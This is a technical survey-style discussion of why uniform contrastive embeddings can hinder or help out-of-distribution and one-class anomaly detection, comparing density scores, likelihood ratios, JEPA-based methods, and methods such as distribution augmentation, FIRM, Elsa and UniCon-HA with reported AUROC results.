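A cap that extends 60 degrees from its center covers a quarter of the sphere in three dimensions, but only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it in 128 dimensions, because almost every direction is nearly at a right angle to the center. Even if none overlapped, such caps around 50,000 training embeddings would cover only 0.004% of the sphere.

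The last column of the table gives the typical distance to the nearest neighbour, calculated as the angle that contains, on average, one of the 50,000 embeddings.

| Dimensions | Share of the sphere within 60° | Angle to the nearest of 50,000 uniform embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.5° |
| 10 | 5.9% | 22° |
| 128 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 69° |

The crowding explanation works in three dimensions but not in 128, where the nearest inlier to a typical outlier is 69 degrees away. Inliers could crowd the outliers in 128 dimensions only if the embeddings had a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few coordinates can describe their positions, and the outliers landed among the inliers.

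But detection should be at chance even without crowding. A new familiar image is also about 69 degrees from its nearest training embedding, so its distance is no smaller than an outlier's. The expected AUROC is 0.5 for any number of training embeddings, as long as they are independent uniform draws. For any two points on a sphere, some reflection swaps them, and the reflected training set is as probable as the original. The inlier and the outlier are therefore equally likely to be the more isolated one. For a particular training set, AUROC can still differ from 0.5 by chance, especially if the outliers' embeddings are all close together.

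But this argument requires the embeddings to be uniform over the whole sphere, which the usual measurements can't confirm. As Fang and colleagues' padding example showed, L_uniform barely changes when the embeddings fill only a 51-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional space. With 50,000 training embeddings in that subspace, a new familiar image is about 57 degrees from its nearest neighbour, while an unfamiliar image that lands in a random direction of the full space is about 76 degrees away. A nearest-neighbour detector would then separate the two groups almost perfectly. A good uniformity score can therefore occur with either chance-level or near-perfect detection.

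### Where unfamiliar inputs land

In the subspace example, detection works only if unfamiliar images are embedded outside the subspace. The contrastive loss doesn't control this because it involves only embeddings of training images. Two encoders can agree on every familiar image, and so have the same loss, while one puts photographs of foxes among the dogs and the other puts them in an empty region. Where an encoder puts the foxes depends on its architecture, its training data and the features it has learned.

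In the special case of perfect uniformity over the whole sphere, the location of the outliers makes no difference to a density score. Real encoders aren't perfectly uniform, and Sohn and colleagues' contrastive features, for example, detected outliers well above chance. For such encoders, the theorem about alignment and uniformity doesn't predict whether detection will be good or poor.

### The best test is a ratio

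Density also leaves out half of what an ideal detector would use. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, establishes that the best way to distinguish two known distributions is to rank inputs by the likelihood ratio

$$r(z) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}.$$

Let *p*_in and *p*_out be the densities of familiar inputs and outliers in the embedding. At any given rate of false alarms, the likelihood ratio *p*_out/*p*_in catches at least as many outliers as any other score. When *p*_in is uniform, the ratio depends only on *p*_out. Suppose all the outliers land within 60 degrees of some point in 128 dimensions. A detector that flags everything in that region would catch all of them and raise a false alarm on fewer than one in a billion familiar inputs. A density score on the same embedding would have an AUROC of 0.5. The embedding contains the information needed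 to detect the outliers, but only someone who knows where they land can use it. If the outliers are spread uniformly too, the ratio is constant, and no score computed from the embedding can do better than chance.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) used the same lemma to defend density scores. If *p*_out is constant wherever familiar inputs occur, the ratio is proportional to 1/*p*_in. Ranking inputs by low density is then the same as ranking them by the ratio, which gives the highest possible AUROC.

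To test this in practice, they fitted a diffusion model to features from image classifiers trained with labels. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into data, and running it backwards gives a density for each input. They tried two scores, the density of the features and the density of the noise that the features turn into. The table shows AUROC in per cent for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The last row gives the *k*-nearest-neighbour distance, which depends on density but doesn't require a density model.

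| Score on the same features | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, density of features | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| Diffusion model, density of noise | 89.4 / 92.5 | 75.9 / 78.1 | 59.1 / 71.1 |
| One Gaussian | 69.2 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 77.2 |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.6 / 60.8 | 55.3 / 55.3 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
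| *k*-nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model performed nearly as well as the nearest-neighbour distance and far better than the simpler density models. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 ImageNet classes, it was near chance for near-OOD inputs and did worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. The nearest-neighbour result supports this explanation, since it shows that the same features contain a usable signal. The optimality result assumes the exact density, and detection clearly depends heavily on how well the density is estimated.

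### Density depends on the coordinates

The optimality result also assumes that outliers are uniform in the space where the detector measures density. Whether they are uniform depends on the choice of coordinates, as does the density. For example, a standard normal variable *x* has a density of 0.40 at *x* = 0 and 0.00013 at *x* = 4, about 3,000 times lower. Replacing each value with its percentile gives both a density of 1, because percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. This conversion is reversible, so it loses no information, but a detector that looks for low density can no longer distinguish the extreme value from the typical one.

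*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) generalises this example. Under weak assumptions, an invertible map can turn any distribution into a uniform one on a cube. Density is then constant, so it fails as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even if the density model is perfect. Typicality, a score that flags inputs whose log density is far from the average, is also constant and fails too. An encoder that made its embeddings exactly uniform without losing information would be a map of this kind.

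Fixing the target distribution in advance doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any inlier and any outlier, there is an invertible map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of the two points. They first transform the data to be uniform, then rotate a small ball centred midway between the two points by half a turn. The rotation fades to nothing at the edge of the ball, and because it preserves volume, the distribution stays uniform. Undoing the first step restores the original distribution, with the two points exchanged. So even if we know that embeddings are Gaussian, we can't conclude that the images in the dense centre are the normal ones.

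In another example, they generated pixels that were mostly near-black, with a few white ones. The white pixels occupy a much smaller volume of colour space than the near-black ones, so both groups have the same density, about 0.001. One dark shade of grey has a density of 0.0001. A perfect density detector flags the grey pixels and accepts the white ones, although most people would pick out the white ones as unusual.

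One reply is that a trained encoder's coordinates are not arbitrary, because it puts similar images close together, which makes distance in its embedding more meaningful than distance in pixel space. Le Lan and Dinh accept that few people choose features in order to defeat a detector, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce the swap in their proof. But a uniform distribution isn't a contrived case, because the uniformity term rewards it.

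Even ordinary rescaling can change which unfamiliar inputs a detector finds. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits density models to the same features with and without standardising each dimension. The models fitted to standardised features were more sensitive to changes in the appearance of familiar classes, while those fitted to raw features were slightly better at detecting new classes.

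The likelihood ratio avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels. But computing the ratio requires specifying *p*_out, the distribution of the outliers. Using a density score implicitly assumes that this distribution is uniform in whatever coordinates the score uses. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes the outliers uniform, but finding it would require knowing how the outliers are distributed.

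### The case for uniformity

The main argument for uniformity is that it preserves details that a classifier of cats and dogs doesn't need, such as a fox's bushy tail. If ten equally common classes each collapse to a single point, the embedding of a training image encodes only its class, which is about 3.3 bits of information. Instance discrimination trains the network to separate every image from every other image, which favors embeddings that keep more detail.

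Theory also supports spreading features evenly. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that when the tasks are unknown in advance, embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Part of their proof uses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. If the features vary less in one direction than in others, a task that depends on that direction needs large weights, so the penalty distorts its predictions more. Equal spread in all directions minimises the error on the worst possible task.

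In high dimensions, an isotropic Gaussian target is almost the same as uniformity on a sphere. The vectors' directions are exactly uniform, and their lengths are nearly constant, typically varying by about 2% in 1,024 dimensions.

LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that learns by predicting the embedding of one altered copy of an image from another. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, write its loss in a form close to

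$$\frac{1}{NVd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\|z_i^v - m_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\text{SIGReg},$$

where *z*_i^v is the embedding of copy *v* of image *i*, before any scaling to length one, and *m*_i is the average over the image's *V* copies. The first term is alignment. The second, called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), replaces the repulsion between negatives. It projects the batch onto random directions *a* and averages the following statistic over them:

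$$N\int w(t)\,\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,\mathrm{i}\,t\,a^\top z_i} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt.$$

The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projected batch, which encodes its whole distribution. The term e^(−*t*²/2) is the characteristic function of a standard normal, and the weight *w*(*t*) keeps the integral finite. The statistic is small when the projections are close to standard normal, and only an isotropic Gaussian has standard normal projections in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier on features trained this way.

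*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives more direct evidence that such features keep information. It proves that alignment plus Gaussian regularisation recovers hidden variables up to a linear transformation, for a broad class of processes in which those variables change by random additive steps. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the right target distribution depends on the shape of the hidden variables. For instance, the positions of a robot arm with two rotating joints form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), for which a Gaussian isn't the natural choice.

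These results concern information about familiar inputs. To predict a label, one can fit a model to labelled examples from the training distribution. This doesn't work for novelty detection, because every training example has the same label, "familiar".

Uniformity helps prediction but can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *SPHERE-JEPA* proves that, among distributions on a given closed surface, the uniform one minimises the worst-case bias of nearest-neighbour prediction. If density varies, a point's neighbours lie mostly on its denser side, so their average label is biased towards that side. Uniform density removes this bias, but it also removes the differences in neighbour distance that a detector relies on.

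### Local stretching as a sign of familiarity

A detector can measure how much the embedding changes when the input changes slightly, as well as where the embedding lies. In the percentile example, the percentiles have constant density, but the slope of the conversion from *x* to percentile varies. A small change in *x* moves the percentile a lot near *x* = 0, where values are common, and barely moves it near *x* = 4. The slope at each point equals the original density, so a detector can still recover that density from the slope.

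Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, apply this idea to encoders. The Jacobian of an encoder, *J*_f(*x*), is the matrix of rates at which each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly the encoder stretches small changes to the image along different directions. For an invertible encoder, the change-of-variables formula is

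$$p_{\text{embedding}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\prod_k \sigma_k(J_f(x))}.$$

If the left side is constant, the product of the singular values must be proportional to the data density. Taking logarithms gives the JEPA-SCORE,

$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k(J_f(x)),$$

which is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. To spread crowded regions of the data evenly, the encoder has to stretch them more than sparse regions.

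Real encoders aren't invertible, because many images can share one embedding. A uniform embedding therefore fixes only an average over each group of images that share an embedding, and the encoder can stretch some images in a group more than others. Balestriero and colleagues address this using alignment. If training reaches its optimum, the images that share an embedding are altered copies of the same original, and averaging over the copies recovers the density of the originals.

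On synthetic data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 across input dimensions and sample sizes. The correlation usually rose with more data, but with 256-dimensional inputs it fell from 0.83 to 0.69 when the sample grew from 1,024 to 2,048.

The paper also reports scores for several large pretrained encoders, including DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The scores cover 5,000 images from each of several datasets, including ImageNet, MNIST digits and Galaxy10, a set of telescope images of galaxies. Datasets absent from the training data, such as Galaxy10, had much lower scores than ImageNet. The paper shows these results as histograms and gives no AUROC, so they are hard to compare with results from other detectors. Within one bird class of ImageNet, the highest-scoring images showed birds in flight and the lowest-scoring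 showed seated birds, so a low score can also mean an uncommon example of a familiar class.

Comparisons between whole datasets can also be misleading. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tested a different novelty score, a network's error in predicting hidden parts of driving videos. They used it to find clips that deserved human review and measured average precision, which is higher when those clips rank near the top. When the review-worthy clips came mainly from different datasets than the routine clips, average precision was 0.89, against a chance level of 0.50. When all the clips came from one dataset, it was 0.29, against a chance level of 0.24. The score mostly reflected which dataset a clip came from. A nearest-neighbour score also did little better than chance on the single dataset, but a classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings reached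 an average precision of 0.50, so the embeddings contained useful information that the novelty scores did not capture. Galaxy10 and ImageNet likewise differ in many ways besides familiarity, so the JEPA-SCORE needs to be tested on near-OOD inputs.

The coordinate objection also applies to the JEPA-SCORE, because the score estimates a density over pixels. Earlier generative models trained on CIFAR-10 failed to flag the house numbers in SVHN as unfamiliar, and sometimes gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that better density estimates wouldn't necessarily fix this. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to gene activity in single cells. Because its data violate the theorem's assumptions, it treats the score as a relative measure and compares only cells of the same type.

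The amount of computation required is another obstacle. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) notes that the Jacobian is often too large to compute exactly for realistic images. *LeCellModel* estimates that computing it for a transformer with over 100 million parameters would take about 2,000 times as much computation as for its own small network.

The JEPA-SCORE and the constant-density argument both also assume that training makes the embeddings uniform or Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg doesn't achieve this. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions that used only 48 of those dimensions, and SIGReg's test accepted all of them as isotropic. When the embeddings used only 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90% of the batches. The test can detect missing dimensions only if the embeddings' spread varies between directions by clearly more than sampling noise would produce.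 Adding more random directions didn't help, because neither the variation in spread nor the noise depends on the number of directions. Larger batches helped because they reduce the noise, and with batches of 1,024 the test correctly rejected the 48-dimensional embeddings. In LeJEPA encoders, too, the effective dimension of the embeddings stayed well below the nominal one throughout training.

Das and Chaudhari also found that the two parts of the loss conflict. Shortening an embedding reduces its alignment penalty, most of all for images whose altered copies have embeddings that point in different directions. Ambiguous images therefore get shorter embeddings, whereas length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Because of this dependence, length may be a sign of unfamiliarity even when the directions are close to uniform.

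## Does uniformity predict detection when there is one normal class?

In Sohn and colleagues' experiments, networks with more uniform embeddings were usually worse at detecting outliers. The relationship was strong at the output of the projection head and weaker in the backbone. But the networks also differed in batch size and training images, and the methods that later improved detection also changed several things at once.

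### Class collision

With one normal class, every negative is also a normal image. In a batch of 32 photographs of frogs, the contrastive loss pushes each anchor away from 62 negatives, all of which are frogs. In a batch from ten equally common classes, only about a tenth of the negatives share the anchor's class. Sohn and colleagues call this repulsion between members of one class "class collision", a term from earlier theoretical work on contrastive learning.

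Other one-class methods do the opposite. Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), introduced in 2018, picks a centre and trains the network to minimise the average squared distance of the normal embeddings from it. For unit-length embeddings, the conflict with contrastive training is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the mean embedding, and let *z* and *z*′ be the embeddings of two independent normal images. Then

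$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - m\|^2 = 1 - \|m\|^2 = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[z^\top z'].$$

If training lowers the average similarity between normal images, their spread around the mean grows by the same amount.

Despite this apparent disadvantage with one normal class, plain contrastive training followed by a kernel density estimate had an AUROC of 89.0% in Sohn and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, while Deep SVDD had 64.8%. The comparison is rough because the Deep SVDD figure comes from an earlier paper with a different implementation. Still, the 24-point gap suggests that a compact normal class doesn't help much if the features contain too little information.

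### Measuring the distance from uniformity

Sohn and colleagues measured uniformity with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. They compared the embeddings with random points drawn uniformly from the sphere. For a kernel *k*, embeddings *z* and *z*′, and uniform points *u* and *u*′,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')].$$

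A perfectly uniform embedding has an MMD of zero, so a higher MMD means less uniformity.

MMD is closely related to L_uniform. If the kernel depends only on the angle between two points, the last two averages equal the same constant *c*, because a uniform distribution has the same density everywhere. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - c.$$

With the Gaussian kernel from L_uniform, the first term is e^(L_uniform), so MMD and L_uniform rank encoders in the same order when the number of dimensions is fixed. MMD is more sensitive near perfect uniformity because it subtracts the constant. In 128 dimensions, for example, a change in L_uniform from −3.75 to −3.60 nearly doubles MMD². The logarithm of MMD, which Sohn and colleagues used for their correlations, therefore separates encoders whose L_uniform scores are almost the same.

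### Batch size

In the first experiment, Sohn and colleagues varied the batch size, doubling it from 8 up to 512. They trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, with five runs for each batch size. For the detector, they used a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary around the training embeddings.

Larger batches made the embeddings at the projection head more uniform, as expected from Wang and Isola's theorem. Detection at the projection head was only slightly better than chance. Smaller batches gave less uniform embeddings, but networks trained with fewer than 16 images per batch learned too little to be useful. A batch of 32 gave the best detection, whereas in ordinary contrastive training for classification, large batches had substantially improved results.

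Uniformity may not be the only reason for this result, because batch size also affects the number of updates to the network. With 5,000 training images and Sohn and colleagues' standard 2,048 passes through the data, a batch size of 32 gives about 320,000 updates, while a batch size of 512 gives about 20,000. A fairer test would hold the number of updates constant.

The choice of 32 also depended on labelled outliers. Sohn and colleagues tuned the batch size, temperature, learning rate and depth of the projection head using 500 normal images and 500 outliers from CIFAR-10, then kept the same settings for their other datasets. A real one-class problem may have no outliers to tune on.

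Other results make it less clear how much batch size matters. Ryser, Sutter and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection by Context Contrasting*, trained a plain contrastive network on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 512. Its backbone features gave an AUROC of 89.2%, almost the same as the 89.0% that Sohn and colleagues got with a batch size of 32. The two setups differ in other ways. For example, Ryser and colleagues averaged a nearest-neighbour score over 40 altered copies of each test image. But the result shows that good detection is possible with a large batch.

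### What the correlation shows

Sohn and colleagues also compared uniformity with detection across 50 networks. Half were plain contrastive networks, and half had also trained on rotated copies of the images. Each half covered five batch sizes, from 32 to 512, with five random seeds per size. The correlation between log MMD and AUROC was 0.914 when they ran the detector on the head's output and 0.774 on the backbone features. In a straight-line fit, log MMD would account for about 84% of the variation in AUROC at the head and 60% at the backbone.

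Both correlations use the MMD of the head's output, so the second relates uniformity in one layer to detection in another. The uniformity of the backbone features remains unknown.

Pooling the two kinds of network also makes the correlations hard to interpret. Training on rotated copies lowered uniformity and improved detection, and this difference alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose uniformity had no relationship with detection among the plain networks or among the rotation-trained ones. If the two groups' averages were six standard deviations apart on both measures, the pooled correlation would still be 0.9, and at four standard deviations it would be 0.8. Separate correlations would show how strong the relationship is within each group, but Sohn and colleagues give only the pooled figures.

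The sample also leaves out the networks trained with batch sizes of 8 and 16. At batch size 8, embeddings were less uniform and detection was still poor, so including these networks would probably have weakened the correlation. The 50 networks come from only ten training setups, all on CIFAR-10.

The plain networks' backbone features scored 89.0%, far better than chance, even though training had pushed the head's output towards uniformity. This is further evidence against a simple rule that uniformity prevents detection. People usually discard the head after training, in which case the relevant correlation is 0.774. That correlation is consistent with some harm from uniformity, but it can't separate that harm from the effects of rotation and batch size.

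### Rotated copies as separate images

The rotated copies come from a method that Sohn and colleagues call distribution augmentation. They rotate each training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and add the results to the training set as new images. The usual alterations still create positive pairs, but an upright dog and the same dog on its side are now negatives for each other.

This could make the normal class more compact. Suppose the network reaches perfect uniformity on the enlarged training set, so that the four orientations together cover the sphere. If the network separates them, each can occupy its own quarter, which leaves three quarters of the sphere free of upright images. A detector fitted only to upright images can then flag inputs that land there as unfamiliar.

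How much this helps depends on where the outliers are embedded. If they are spread evenly over the sphere, three quarters of them fall outside the normal region and the rest tie with the normal images, so a perfect density score has an AUROC of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Without the rotated copies, the same score would be at chance. The example shows that a uniform training distribution can contain a non-uniform normal class.

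Rotation also reduces the share of the repulsion that acts within the normal class. If the four orientations are equally common, only about a quarter of an upright image's negatives are upright.

On CIFAR-10, distribution augmentation raised the AUROC of the backbone features from 89.0% to 92.5%. Both results used a batch size of 32, so batch size doesn't explain the gain. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a kernel SVM and a linear SVM. The kernel SVM can fit a curved boundary. On unit-length embeddings, the linear SVM can only accept a single cap of the sphere, so it should benefit more if the normal class becomes compact.

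| Dataset | Kernel SVM, plain | Kernel SVM, rotated copies | Linear SVM, plain | Linear SVM, rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 classes | 82.4 | 86.5 | 74.9 | 81.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.9 | 94.8 | 92.3 | 93.7 |
| Cats and dogs | 87.7 | 89.6 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| CelebA (faces; glasses are the anomaly) | 83.5 | 84.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |

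On the first four datasets, the gain was larger with the linear SVM, which supports the compactness explanation. But on CelebA, the linear SVM did best on plain contrastive features, and rotated copies made it worse.

Further evidence for compactness comes from Sohn and colleagues, who found that a single Gaussian fitted to the rotation-trained CIFAR-10 features had an AUROC of 92.0%, close to the 92.4% of a kernel density estimate. This shows that the normal class has a simple shape, but it may still cover a large part of the sphere, because a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere also looks much like a Gaussian.

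The change in AUROC also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. AUROC rose from 86.0% to 96.5% for ships but only from 87.7% to 88.1% for birds. One of the twenty CIFAR-100 groups improved from 60.0% to 85.1%, and another fell from 77.0% to 73.4%.

### Other explanations for the gain

One experiment suggests that compactness isn't the whole explanation. Sohn and colleagues added horizontally flipped copies instead of rotated ones, and AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 90.7%. Cars face left about as often as they face right, so the flipped images have nearly the same distribution as the originals. The two sets therefore can't occupy separate halves of the sphere, and the normal class shouldn't become more compact.

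The gain might come from the larger number of training images or from a change in the positive pairs. In this experiment, flipping no longer created positive pairs, so the network didn't have to ignore the direction an object faces. Combining flips with 90-degree rotations gave the best single-network result, 93.7%.

Rotation could also help by teaching the network what normal objects look like when upright. Sohn and colleagues trained another set of networks only to predict how far an image had been rotated. The loss for this task has no term that spreads images over a sphere, yet the features reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 with a kernel density estimate, more than two points above plain contrastive training. On MVTec, which contains photographs of factory products with and without defects, rotation prediction reached 86.3%, against 80.2% for plain contrastive training and 86.5% with distribution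 augmentation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the rotation task itself.

When Sohn and colleagues randomly rotated the CIFAR-10 images before training, rotation prediction fell to 60.7%, because the network could no longer tell which way up an image had started. Distribution augmentation stayed at 92.4%, which makes sense because a photograph has the same four rotations whichever way up it starts. It therefore doesn't require rotated images to be abnormal.

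Real outliers in the training data can also reduce class collision, because they provide negatives from outside the normal class. Sohn and colleagues mixed unlabelled outliers into the training set at rates from 0.5% to 10%. Performance fell when they fitted the detector to the same mixed data. But when they fitted it to 50 or 100 clean normal images, the contrastive features improved as the share of outliers grew. Rotation prediction got worse in the same test, because it gives normal images and outliers the same rotation labels.

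### Letting normal images attract one another

Distribution augmentation keeps the repulsion between normal images but gives it less weight. A more direct remedy is to make normal images positives for one another. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Lunardi, Banabila et al., 2025) does this with FIRM (Focused In-distribution Representation Modeling), which uses the supervised contrastive loss and alters normal images to create synthetic outliers that stand in for real anomalies.

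In FIRM, a normal image's positives are all the other normal images in the batch, including its own second copy. A synthetic outlier has only its second copy as a positive, so different synthetic outliers repel each other. This is meant to make the normal class compact and keep the synthetic outliers spread out.

Lunardi and colleagues compared FIRM with three other choices of positives. All four versions used the same network, a batch size of 32, and rotated copies as synthetic outliers. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of a nearest-neighbour score computed on the backbone features.

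| Positives of a normal image | Positives of a rotated image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 groups | Fashion-MNIST | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its second copy | Its second copy | 92.2 | 86.3 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| All normal images | All rotated images | 86.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 58.2 |
| All normal images | Images with the same rotation | 92.5 | 85.9 | 96.6 | 89.2 |
| All normal images (FIRM) | Its second copy | 93.4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 90.4 |

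Treating all synthetic outliers as positives for one another (second row) lowered AUROC by almost 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 30 on cats and dogs, compared with the first row. Giving each rotation its own label reversed most of this loss. For birds, a difficult class in CIFAR-10, this change raised AUROC from 65.8% to 90.3% in a related test that averaged over five neighbours.

The theorem of Graf and colleagues helps explain the failure. With two labels, the supervised loss is smallest when all normal images share one embedding and all rotated images share another. The network then only needs to record whether an image is upright, which doesn't help distinguish an upright bird from an upright frog. With separate labels for each rotation, the network must record the angle. In FIRM, it must also tell individual rotated images apart, so training favors keeping details that might reveal a real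 outlier.

Whether grouping the outliers does harm also depends on what they are. Lunardi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300,000 photographs from an outside collection instead of rotated copies. On CIFAR-10, treating these photographs as one group gave 95.5%, using only each image's second copy as its positive gave 91.7%, and FIRM gave 97.4%. One likely reason grouping worked better here is that separating a normal class such as frogs from thousands of other subjects requires features that are useful for the actual test, even when those subjects are all labelled as one class.

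Synthetic outliers can also be too similar to normal images. A rotated photograph of a plane still looks like an ordinary plane. On this class, FIRM scored 89.7%, slightly below the 90.8% of the version with one positive per image. When Lunardi and colleagues used outside photographs as outliers, FIRM's score for planes rose to 97.6%.

### How much does compactness add?

The first and last rows of the table differ only in whether normal images attract one another. This comparison comes closer to testing compactness than Sohn and colleagues' correlation does, because both rows use the same rotated copies. The gain on CIFAR-10 was 1.2 points.

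Even FIRM's gain depends on how the detector scores images. Averaging over five neighbours instead of using one reduced FIRM's lead to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 (93.4% against 93.0%) and 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 (87.9% against 87.7%). With a score based on the distance to the centre of the normal class, the lead on CIFAR-10 was 8.6 points (92.8% against 84.2%). A compact normal class therefore helps a lot when the detector uses the distance to a single centre, but makes little difference when it uses the distances to nearby training images.

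Compactness made a larger difference for factory defects. In a simplified test on MVTec, Lunardi and colleagues created synthetic defects by blending patches from one part of an image into another. FIRM reached 95.0%, compared with 90.0% with one positive per image and 84.3% when all defective images were mutual positives. Good parts of one type look nearly identical, so there is especially little reason to push their embeddings apart. Results varied widely between products. On screws, FIRM scored 96.7% and the version with mutual positives scored 39.8%, but on pills the version with mutual positives scored higher, 97.0% to 92.8%.

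Lunardi and colleagues tested FIRM on four difficult CIFAR-10 classes with batch sizes from 16 to 2,048 and found that smaller batches worked better. FIRM's loss pulls normal images together, so it should have been less sensitive to batch size if large batches did harm only by making those images repel one another. The number of updates, or the repulsion between synthetic outliers, may also matter.

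### Prototypes and centres

Some methods train the network to gather normal images around chosen points. Han, Song and colleagues (2021) note in *Elsa* that the uniformity term lowers the density at the training images, while a density score needs that density to be high. Reversing the term would pull all images to a single point, so their method begins with ordinary contrastive training and then switches to a different loss.

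In the second stage, Elsa clusters the normal embeddings and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. The normality score of an input is

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{p} \exp\left(\frac{\cos(f(x), p)}{\tau}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the prototypes *p*. Training raises this score for unlabelled and normal images and lowers it for a small set of labelled anomalies. It also recalculates the prototypes every few passes through the data. Normal images can thus form several compact groups, such as different shapes of plane, without all gathering in one place. With only one prototype, the method failed to converge.

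With 5% of the training data labelled, Elsa reached 85.7% on CIFAR-10. An extended version, Elsa+, reached 95.2%, but it also trains on rotated copies and averages the score over several altered versions of each test image. CSI, an earlier method that combines contrastive learning with rotation prediction, reached 94.3% without labelled anomalies. The prototypes therefore explain at most a small part of Elsa+'s high score on clean data.

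They may be more useful when the training set contains hidden anomalies. With 10% contamination, CSI fell to 84.5% and Elsa+ to 91.1%. Han and colleagues attribute CSI's decline to uniformity. But Elsa+ also learned from labelled anomalies, which could make a network more robust regardless of its uniformity.

Han and colleagues tested individual parts of Elsa+ on the plane class, with 5% labels and 5% contamination. Replacing the prototype score with one that sums similarities to all training images reduced AUROC from 91.4% to 81.6%. The choice of score therefore mattered a great deal, but this test doesn't show how uniformity affects detection, because it compares scoring rules and covers only one class.

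COCA, a method for time series such as sensor readings, removes negatives altogether. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Contrastive One-Class Time Series Anomaly Detection*, encode each series and then train a second network to reconstruct that encoding. They treat the encoding and its reconstruction as a positive pair. If *q* and *q*′ are the two unit-length vectors and *c* is the centre of the normal class, the main term of the loss is the average of

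$$[1 - \cos(q, c)] + [1 - \cos(q', c)].$$

Pulling both vectors towards one centre also brings them closer to each other, so this term provides both alignment and compactness. A second term penalises the network when the standard deviation of the vectors falls below a target, which discourages it from giving every series the same embedding. The loss therefore requires a minimum amount of variation instead of uniformity. Wang and colleagues choose the weight of this second term by trying several values below one, because too much spreading would work against the pull towards the centre.

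The mean-shifted contrastive loss of Reiss and Hoshen keeps the repulsion but measures angles from the mean of the normal features. Normal images can then spread out around their mean without having to move away from it. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the method relies on a pretrained network, so its features already contain information from many other kinds of image. *No Shifted Augmentations* (2022) instead changes the network's architecture to make the normal class compact, and avoids rotated copies.

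### Combining compactness with repulsion

Like FIRM, unilaterally aggregated contrastive learning (UniCon-HA) pulls normal images together and pushes them away from rotated copies. It also weights pairs by their distance and applies losses at several layers, with different image alterations at each layer. In Ryser and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it reached 94.4%, compared with 89.2% for plain contrastive training and 94.6% for CSI.

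UniCon-HA didn't outperform plain contrastive training on every dataset. On cats and dogs, it scored 67.9%, compared with 84.7% for plain contrastive training. On pneumonia in chest X-rays, it scored 86.4%, compared with 91.0%. But on melanoma in photographs of skin, UniCon-HA led by 91.1% to 72.9%. The plain method's clear lead on two of these datasets suggests that repulsion between normal images isn't always the main obstacle.

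Ryser and colleagues' own method, Con₂, keeps some of that repulsion. It makes a transformed version of each image, for example by turning it upside down or inverting its colours. One part of the loss gathers the original images into one cluster and the transformed images into another. A second part pulls all versions of the same image together and pushes them away from every other image. The second part's weight rises from zero to one during training.

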